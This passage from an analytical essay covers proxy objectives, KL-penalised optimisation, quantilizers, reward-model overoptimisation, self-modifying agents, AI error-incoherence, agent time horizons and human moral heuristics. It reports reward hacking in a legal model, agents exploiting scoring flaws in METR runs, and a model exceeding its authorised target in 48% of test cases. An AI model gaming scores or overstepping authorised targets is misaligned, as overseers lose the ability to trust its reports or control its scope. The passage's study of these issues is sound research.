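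The $N^2$ in the formula is less convincing. Nayebi adds up the bits required for every pair of agents, but one message can serve many pairs. With one objective and 100 agents, the sum is about 27,600 bits. Fewer than 3,000 would be enough if 99 agents sent their rounded numbers to the remaining agent, who added them up and sent everyone the total. This example therefore supports a communication requirement that grows with the number of objectives better than one that grows with the square of the number of agents.

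In a summary of a later version, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi also treats the number of objectives as the more fundamental bottleneck. Nayebi then claims that reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its objective, is inevitable when there are very many possible states. Worst-case bounds don't support a claim that strong. As in Theorem 1, the totals become enormous because agreeing on one thing reveals nothing about the next. Nayebi advises choosing a small set of objectives with a simple structure, which makes sense even if the bounds are loose.

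### Staying close to a base policy

An agent that doesn't pursue its proxy all the way can benefit from even a poor one. In Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, the agent picks a policy at random from a distribution $P$, chosen to maximise

$$\lambda\cdot(\text{expected proxy reward})-d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

Here $P_0$ is a base distribution, spread evenly over the best uninformed policies. The KL divergence $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$, and extends the coin formula to any number of options. The number $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. When $\lambda = 0$, the agent keeps $P_0$, and as $\lambda$ grows, it comes closer to maximising the proxy.

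The solution multiplies each policy's base probability by $e^{\lambda f}$, where $f$ is the policy's expected proxy reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reservoir agent starts with 1,000 equally likely policies. Of these, 899 do nothing useful and score 0 on both the proxy (the groundwater measure) and the true reward. Another 100 irrigate well and score 1 on both. The last policy keeps the fields under water, which scores 3 on the proxy and −1 on the true reward.

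| Pressure $\lambda$ | Chance of irrigating well | Chance of flooding the fields | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.7% | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 6.3% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 18% | 74% | −0.55 |

By Theorem 3, for any number of bits, however small, some proxy carrying no more than that much information lets the agent do better than $V_0$ at some value of $\lambda$. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true performance. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus unrelated noise. This proxy still favours better policies slightly on average, so the first small increase in pressure helps.

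The theorem shows only that some proxy with few bits is useful. The designer's own proxy may be different, and its errors may favour bad policies. The theorem also gives no way to find the right pressure. In the table, the agent does best at a pressure of around 1.5, but we can see this only from the true reward in the last column, which a designer who needs a proxy can't easily measure.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit optimisation, called a quantilizer. It ranks policies by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution. With $q=0.1$, the reservoir agent picks from its top 100 policies. Ninety-nine of them irrigate well and one floods the fields, so the agent's expected true reward is 0.98, far better than anything in the table.

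No policy can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With $q=0.1$, a disaster with a base probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 100,000, however high its proxy score. The KL penalty sets no such cap. At a pressure of 1.5, the flooding policy is 63 times as likely as in the base distribution because its proxy score is so high. If that score were only 1.1, the penalty would work well too, and the result at a pressure of 5 would be about 0.91.

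The cap applies only if the agent chooses a whole policy at once. If it chose from the top tenth separately on each of 30 days, a harmful sequence of actions could become up to $10^{30}$ times as likely, a limit too loose to offer any protection. The cap also limits how likely rare good outcomes can become. If the base distribution has one chance in a billion of finding a cure for cancer, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ has at most one in 100 million. Staying close to a base policy therefore removes much of the reason for scoring outcomes.

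### What experiments on reward models have found

Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty. They often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how this goes wrong by replacing people with a fixed "gold" reward model, training proxy reward models on its judgments, and optimising answers against the proxies. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Beyond some point it levelled off or fell, while the proxy score could keep rising.

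Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how this depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the true rewards of the possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average gain over the base policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed for the policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. Picking the best of 1,000 answers uses a divergence of about 5.9, which limits the gain to 3.4 standard deviations. Picking with a perfect judge would gain 3.2 standard deviations, the same number as in the optimizer's curse. The share of that 3.2 that is real depends on how accurate the scores are, ranging from none if they are pure noise to all of it if they are exact.

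More data helps slowly. If every answer suits every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit that the data puts on the gain by only 37 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score reached at any number of answers.

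For the smallest proxy with error-free comparisons, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so this experiment barely distinguishes between the two. It is strong evidence against faster growth, since a curve proportional to $\sqrt M$ explained only 80 percent. In practice, developers should let a model's divergence from its base grow only with the logarithm of the data, so that each thousandfold increase in comparisons adds the same amount to the permitted divergence.

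Newer work shows similar problems in other settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality also degrades at high KL divergence in methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward that favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

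These experiments are good evidence that strong optimisation of a learned proxy wastes effort and can undo earlier gains, but much weaker evidence about whether it could cause a catastrophe. The systems produced text for a scorer, so the worst measurable result was a bad answer. The gold model is also a stand-in for human judgment, and may have flaws that the proxies also learned.

### Agents that can change themselves

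An agent might also alter its own program, either directly or by influencing the people who maintain it. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that having this option is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that judges its future by its present objective. Tětek and colleagues show that it may be harmful for an agent that optimises imperfectly.

They consider an agent whose choices earn at most $\epsilon$ less than the best possible discounted total, counted from the start. After it has been free to modify itself, its expected loss at step $t$, counted from that step onward, can be as large as

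$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

A loss of 1 at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}$ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a small loss at the start may install a program that will do very badly later. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent always tolerates a loss of 1 out of a possible 100. The possible loss is 2.7 after 100 steps and 20 after 300. It reaches the full 100 after 459 steps, when all the rewards still to come fall within the one percent tolerance. With a discount factor of 0.9, it reaches 100 after only 44 steps.

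This is a worst case in which the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, nobody corrects it, and its errors happen to favour harmful changes. If the designer really values the future as little as the discount factor implies, she loses at most $\epsilon$. The result matters to a designer who cares about the distant future but discounts it to make training or planning manageable.

Tětek and colleagues find no such growth for an agent that optimises perfectly but has a wrong objective, wrong beliefs or too low a discount factor. It has no reason to replace its present program, which it judges to be the best, with one it judges to be worse. Its loss can still be large from the start, as the bound of 99.5 for wrong beliefs shows. An agent whose objective is to flood the fields would also keep that objective, so stability helps only if the objective was nearly right.

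This result is compatible with Theorem 3, in which weaker optimisation makes the agent safer, because the two agents fall short of the optimum in different ways. In Theorem 3, a penalty holds the agent close to policies known to do little harm. The self-modifying agent instead makes mistakes, which are limited only by how much value they lose by the agent's own discounted measure. A designer who wants protection from a flawed proxy therefore has to control both how the agent falls short of the optimum and by how much.

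## How do current AI systems fail on long tasks?

An agent whose objective is to flood the fields does the most damage if it sticks to that objective for months. If it loses track of its plan after a few days, it may still ruin a crop, but it won't keep the valley under water. In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) distinguished two ways an AI could go wrong. It could be "supercoherent" and consistently pursue one wrong goal, as in the classic fear of an AI that covers the Earth in paperclip factories because someone asked it for paperclips. It could also pursue no consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein's example is people, who are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet but often undermine their own plans.

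### Steady errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this distinction into a measurement. They asked a model the same question many times and compared its answers with one another and with the right answer. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of the individual answers around their average. For squared errors,

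$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right amount of water to release is 10 units, and three agents each answer four times.

| Answers | Bias squared | Variance | Average squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

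The first two agents are equally inaccurate, but only the first is wrong in a consistent way. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

Answers to multiple-choice questions can't be averaged like amounts of water, so there they use the probabilities $f$ that the model gives to the options:

$$\text{error}=d_{\text{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}\left[d_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\right]$$

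Here $y$ puts all the probability on the right option, and $\bar f$ is the geometric mean of the model's answers, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 90 percent on one attempt and 10 percent on the next. Then $\bar f$ is 50 percent for each option, and the error is 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit is bias and 0.74 is variance, for an error-incoherence of 0.42. More than half of the error counts as bias, even though the model doesn't consistently prefer the wrong option. A large bias on this measure can therefore come from inconsistent answers as well as from a consistent mistake.

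### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench). For the repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed, with the target of passing them all. They also included questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

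Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software task, with the number of actions. This could be because models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more scattered.

That comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter in answers. Short arguments may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while longer arguments can support any of them. The questions themselves would then lead to more varied answers on long attempts, whichever model was answering.

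Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat more scattered errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Accuracy improved with size on both. Hägele and colleagues also include a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, organisations, well-known humans and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are impressions, and people may call a company incoherent just because it does many different things.

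Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. If the third agent in the table averaged four independent answers before releasing any water, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its total error from 13 to 10. Averaging more answers would reduce the error further, but not below the 9 that comes from bias.

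Averaging works for advice, but an agent can release the same water only once, so it can't average the results of 32 releases. If there is time, it can still compare several recommendations before each release.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that lets them think for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the main result, because a budget applies to all attempts, whereas the main result comes from comparing attempts that happened to run long with attempts that didn't. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes, but the developers haven't published how the budgets work.

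### An experiment in following a path

The paper's best-controlled test of long execution uses small networks trained from scratch. Hägele and colleagues used an ordinary algorithm to descend a bowl-shaped mathematical surface towards its lowest point in steps of fixed length. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each step from the current position. In the test, each network continued from its own previous steps, so its errors could compound like those of a world model that takes its own predictions as input.

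Error-incoherence rose as the walks went on. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it over many actions.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published online, points out that the bias in these data can also be read as a lack of ability. The smaller networks reached a point where they could no longer follow the path, and stayed there. Stopping at the same wrong place produces bias, even though none of the networks had learned to seek some other point. The experiment therefore shows that long execution is hard to learn, but it shows very little about how often capable systems acquire wrong aims.

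### Can scattered errors hide a steady aim?

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They expect future failures to look more like such industrial accidents than like an AI consistently pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue.

According to the critique, error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the total error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, even though it hardly ever made a mistake and could be extremely good at pursuing its goal. Another criticism is that the paper overstates the effect of model size. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, errors became more consistent with size in four of five groups of questions. One of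 the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

The measure's result also depends on what the researchers record. Suppose an agent trying to raise groundwater uses a different trick on each attempt, first flooding the fields, then blocking a drain, then tampering with the gauge. A researcher who records its actions will see varied behavior, while one who records the gauge reading will see the same result every time. Similarly, a beginner at chess loses in many different ways while trying to win every game.

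Bias is also defined only relative to a known right answer. This works for science questions, but nobody knows how much water a reservoir should release to serve the next thirty years of harvests. For the open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every attempt, which is some evidence against that model having a fixed hidden policy on the subject.

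The tasks leave out most of what makes a wrong objective dangerous. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into error from missing the training objective and error from training on the wrong objective, and they believe the second was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it will come to dominate when an objective is badly specified, because more capable models reduce the other errors but not this one. Their results are therefore compatible with Goodhart's law, and they recommend more work on misspecified goals.

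The models date from 2025, and the tasks are short compared with what agents attempt now. Incidents in 2026, including the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* refers to, also showed agents pursuing unintended aims over many steps. OpenAI afterwards built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. It is hard to describe GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in those cases as the loss of any goal. OpenAI ran the test on its own models, and a zero on one test doesn't show that the tendency is gone.

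### When one mistake ends the attempt

An agent that has the right goal and remembers it can still fail a long task through occasional mistakes. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake is fatal, its chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to 90 percent. The agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at the lower reliability and 693 at the higher one, so with a tenth as many mistakes it can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

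If every mistake were fatal, the reservoir agent would have to get fewer than one in 16,000 of its daily decisions wrong to have an even chance of lasting thirty years. Most mistakes at a reservoir aren't fatal, because an operator who releases too little today can release more tomorrow. An agent that is 99 percent reliable per step and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes in time does as well as one that is 99.9 percent reliable and repairs none. But some mistakes, such as draining the reservoir before a drought, can't be repaired.

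Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model this simple fitted measurements of real agents well. The measurements came from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. Ord supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

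$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. This is the law of radioactive decay, and $h$ is the agent's half-life. An agent that has survived one half-life still has an even chance of surviving another. The reason for expecting such a law, according to Forethought's edition of the essay, is that a task may consist of many steps, each of which can end the attempt.

### Testing the half-life on Claude Mythos Preview

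Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 in the formula gives $t=0.32h$, the length of task an agent should complete 80% of the time. In May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a measured value of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The gap may be larger, since 16 hours is a lower limit.

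Ord had already given up the constant rate by then. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, $k$, to the formula:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The failure rate is constant when $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on when $k<1$. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were significantly below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. For humans, $k$ was about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

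| Length of task | Constant rate ($k=1$) | AI agents ($k=0.6$) | Humans ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With $k=0.6$ and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Mythos Preview should have an 80% horizon of 2 hours and 25 minutes. A 50% horizon of 20.5 hours would give the reported 3 hours and 6 minutes. The falling rate fits much better than the constant one, but this is a weak test because METR derives both horizons from a single smooth curve fitted to all of an agent's results, and it calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

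One likely reason the failure rate would fall is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of success on every task, only about 3 percent of the tasks would have had the same result all six times.

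An agent that is still on course after an hour is more likely to be working on a task it can do, so it is less likely to fail in the next hour. The same figures suggest that many failures are systematic. An agent that fails a task six times out of six may lack a skill or knowledge that the task requires, in which case trying again won't help. It may still be trying to do exactly what its designer wants.

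The formulas disagree most at high reliability. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the constant rate gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, while $k=0.6$ gives 50 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, according to Ord, makes the 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task current agents can do with 99% reliability, although much useful work requires that reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

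### What a time horizon measures

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The people METR uses for comparison are skilled but new to the project, so an expert who knows it well might need much less time.

METR also counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. If the reservoir agent sees the full state each morning and has learned good values, choosing the day's release may be a task of a few minutes. A time horizon of hours would then not prevent the agent from running the reservoir for decades, but it would be an obstacle to redesigning the irrigation system, where a mistake in the second week may not become visible until the tenth.

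The longest time horizon estimates are also the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The agent had solved most of the available tasks, so few remained that could show where it would start to fail. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

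Even precise horizons would be hard to compare with one another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs from 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is further evidence against a constant chance of failure per minute. If the chance were constant, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would complete 95 percent of two-minute tasks and half of thirty-minute ones, but Fithian's curve implies that the two success rates would be much closer.

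Some runs scored as successes are actually failures. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. An agent that exploits a flaw in the scoring has completed a different long task from the one its designers intended. Automatic scoring would count its run as evidence of reliability, though the run is closer to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

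### Tasks without an automatic score

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's attempt to measure more of the work involved in AI research. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

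Random slips probably don't explain a result of zero, because some attempts should have escaped them, unless there were very few attempts. The models more likely lacked judgement about what makes an evaluation useful. Newsroom America suggests that the way developers train models is one reason. Reinforcement learning has worked well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with thirty years of harvests.

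The gap may be wider in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Employees choose which tasks to hand over and may pick harder ones as the systems improve, which could explain part of the slow growth. But METR's earlier findings also suggest a wider gap. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score.

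## How do people handle distant consequences, and where do learned systems differ?

Most of the work people do is messy and has no automatic score. A student can spend fifteen years becoming a doctor, without a simulator or a second attempt, and may never work out in detail where each step will lead. She relies largely on habit and on concern for what other people will think of her.

### Habits that outlast their reasons

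*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) compares human moral judgement with the two main kinds of reinforcement learning. Some of our choices come from something like a planner with a world model. Planning works for choosing a mortgage, because mortgages differ in a few numbers, but works badly for choosing a house, because houses differ in too many related ways. Other choices come from something like model-free learning, which attaches a value to the action itself without recording why the action has that value.

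An experiment with rats can show whether an animal acts for an expected outcome or because the action itself has acquired value. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in food, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, although it no longer wants the food. Pressing itself has acquired value, much as a full reservoir in May can acquire value from the September harvest that depends on it. Under other conditions rats stop pressing, so they seem to have both mechanisms.

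People also seem to react to harmful actions apart from their expected outcomes. In a 2012 study by Cushman and colleagues, participants performed pretend harm, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, even though they knew nobody would get hurt. People who watched someone else do the same thing reacted no more than people in a harmless control condition. This suggests that the participants were reacting to performing the action, since imagining an injury should have affected the people watching too.

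These aversions also predict moral opinions. Cushman describes studies that asked people how upset they would feel if they stabbed a fellow actor with a stage knife. Those who expected to be more upset were more likely to reject harming one person to save several, even when the questions were asked two years apart. Expected distress at seeing a footballer break his leg predicted these opinions weakly at best.

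An aversion to harmful actions can prevent distant harm even when the agent doesn't forecast it. But the aversion can also persist after the reason for it is gone, as the rat's lever pressing did.

### How habits and plans combine

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds to the planner and the learned values a reflex that tends to make people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. In this model, all three add support for particular actions, and the choice depends on the total support for each action.

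Her main example is a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless a large man's body stops it. People are much less willing to approve of pushing him off a footbridge than of dropping him through a trapdoor, though the outcomes are identical. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the planner gives both actions +4 for the lives saved and the reflex gives both −2. Pushing people has usually gone badly, so its learned value is −3, while flipping a switch, which opens the trapdoor, has a learned value of −1. The totals are −1 for pushing and +1 for the trapdoor. A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-V})$, converts a total $V$ into a probability of acting, giving 27 percent for pushing and 73 percent for the trapdoor.

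Crockett suggests that the reflex also interrupts planning. When people imagine a sequence of events and reach a bad one, they tend to stop there and give less weight to whatever follows, which researchers call pruning. Suppose the reservoir's operator could leave some fields dry for a summer. This would be a loss of 1, but the dry ground would let her rebuild a canal worth 5. If she gives half weight to the dry summer and everything that depends on it, the plan seems to be worth 2 instead of 4, and she would choose a plan worth 3 over it.

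If the dry fields are only a side effect of the rebuilding, she can ignore half the loss from them and still count the canal's full value, so the plan seems to be worth 4.5. Crockett uses this difference to explain why people condemn harm done as a means more than harm that is a side effect. The model fits many findings, but Crockett built it largely to explain results that were already known. Pruning reduces the thinking needed to plan, but it discards plans that accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

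### Learning which way of deciding works

People can also learn from outcomes when to trust a rule. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 participants in four experiments a series of 13 realistic dilemmas. Each dilemma set a moral rule against cost-benefit reasoning, defined as weighing the obvious outcomes by their probability and the number of people affected. Participants saw the outcome after each choice. For a random half of them, cost-benefit choices always turned out well and rule-following badly. For the other half, the outcomes were reversed.

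In the first experiment, with 387 people, participants changed their decisions in the direction the outcomes favoured.

| What led to good outcomes | Cost-benefit choices in the first dilemma | In the last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit reasoning | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Moral rules | 55.7% | 44.3% |

The second experiment tested whether this learning carried over to a decision about real money. Participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and a charity for conventional medical research. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity an average of £97.70, while the others gave it £86.73. This difference is weak evidence that the learning carried over, and the third experiment, with more than twice as many people, found no clear average effect on donations. The effect was clearer among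 participants whose earlier choices suggested that they had learned about ways of deciding in general. The fourth experiment found an effect among such participants even in an apparently unrelated study about two hours later.

People learned different things depending on which strategy succeeded. According to computer models of their choices in the last three experiments, 86 to 93 percent of participants learned about strategies when cost-benefit reasoning succeeded. When following rules succeeded, only 28 to 42 percent learned about strategies, and most of the others seem to have learned something cruder about whether to act or do nothing.

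Maier and colleagues also asked people to imagine harmless versions of harmful acts, such as shooting a prop gun. The two groups reacted about equally, so the thirteen outcomes had apparently not changed people's aversions, though they had changed what people expected from rules and calculation. This is evidence against the simple view that following rules is just model-free habit.

Other studies find that people learn quickly and keep some detail about outcomes. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants learned arbitrary new moral rules from feedback within 30 trials. Neuroscience News' *Juggling Morality While We Learn* describes a study in which people weighed money for themselves against electric shocks for someone else. A model that predicted the money and the shocks separately fitted their choices better than one that combined past outcomes into a single score. Separate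 predictions let people adjust at once when their priorities change, so someone who no longer needs the money can choose differently without relearning the value of each action.

In all these experiments, feedback came soon after the choice. A reservoir operator sees perhaps one thirty-year outcome in her career, so she can't learn from feedback which rules serve the valley in the long run and has to rely on what others tell her. Crockett suggests that instruction can give actions a negative value before anyone has tried them, as when parents warn a child not to push people.

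### Impatience that fades with distance

People often care much more about today than tomorrow, but not much more about day 30 than day 31. A constant discount factor can't represent this. Benthall and Lujan describe an alternative that the economist David Laibson introduced, in which a person values a stream of benefits $u_0,u_1,u_2,\ldots$ at

$$u_0+\beta\left(\delta u_1+\delta^2u_2+\delta^3u_3+\cdots\right)$$

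Here $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor, and $\beta$ is an extra reduction for everything that isn't immediate. Suppose $\beta=0.7$ and $\delta=0.99$ per day, and a farmer can have 10 sacks of grain today or 12 tomorrow. Twelve sacks tomorrow are worth 8.3 sacks today to her, so she takes the 10. If the choice is between 10 sacks in 30 days and 12 in 31 days, she prefers to wait, because $\beta$ reduces both values by the same proportion. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and takes the 10, though she has learned nothing new.

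An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.99 would wait in both cases, while one with a factor of 0.7 would take the 10 sacks in both. The second agent may be short-sighted, but delay alone never makes it abandon its plan. Benthall and Lujan report that, in Laibson's model, even people who foresee their own reversals save less than they would with constant discounting.

A person can discount steeply at first and still care about the distant future. With $\beta=0.7$ and $\delta=0.9999$ per day, a harvest thirty years away keeps 23 percent of the weight of one today. A constant daily discount factor with the same first-day drop would leave almost nothing after a month. The farmer's problem is therefore more the daily temptation to put off starting until tomorrow than a lack of concern for the distant harvest.

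### Approval along the way

A reward for the first step can help people resist that temptation. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed to resemble the human brain, argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that people mostly get this reward from each other. He thinks the brain has an innate "Approval Reward", which makes us feel good when people we respect seem pleased with us and bad when they don't. It also works when we only imagine what they would think.

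Byrnes gives the example of an 18-year-old who plans to be a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. She has never been a doctor, so no reward from that job can have spread back to her earlier decisions. He says her motivation is almost always immediate approval, real or imagined. Similarly, someone saving for a car gives up some pleasures today but also feels proud, and perhaps tells friends how the plan is going.

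Plans that depend on approval in this way are easy to find, but the examples don't support "almost always". The student might also act because she can imagine the job and wants it, which is ordinary planning. The brain circuit Byrnes has in mind is also hypothetical.

Other people's approval can keep someone working on a plan for years, whether or not the plan is good. People in the valley may admire an operator for a new dam that will fill with silt in twenty years. Her desire for their approval could discourage her only if they foresaw the silt.

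### Are these habits a good use of limited thought?

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a general explanation for such shortcuts in 2020, called resource-rational analysis. As Benthall and Lujan describe it, the agent chooses its way of deciding by weighing the expected results against the cost of thinking:

$$h^*=\operatorname{argmax}_{h}\left(\mathbb{E}[u\mid h]-\text{cost}(h)\right)$$

Here $h$ is a decision procedure, $u$ is the utility of its results, and the cost term covers time and mental effort. This term makes thinking lower the score directly, whereas in Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, slow thinking lowers the score only by delaying action.

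Suppose the reservoir operator gets an average payoff of 0.80 by following a habit, minus 0.01 for effort. A careful forecast would give her 0.90, minus 0.15 for effort. The habit is better, at 0.79 against 0.75. If both payoffs double and the deductions for effort stay the same, the forecast is better, at 1.65 against 1.59. The theory therefore predicts that she will switch to forecasting once the payoffs rise by more than 40 percent.

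If she keeps to her habit even when the stakes are ten times as high, a defender of the theory can say that forecasting must cost her more than 1.01, perhaps because it makes her anxious. The habit then counts as rational again. A defender who can choose the costs freely can make almost any behaviour rational in this way. Similarly, a philosopher can restate any ban on lying as a ranking of outcomes.

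The theory can be proved wrong only if someone specifies in advance how much people will give up to avoid thinking ahead. If the operator will give up 0.15 to avoid a forecast in one task, the same figure should predict when she switches in another. The fake gun is a harder case because participants already knew it was harmless, so thinking again would have taken very little effort. A defender could plausibly say that a general aversion saves people from having to check every gun, but without separate measurements of the effort involved, no result of the experiment could have counted against that explanation.

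### Where learned systems differ

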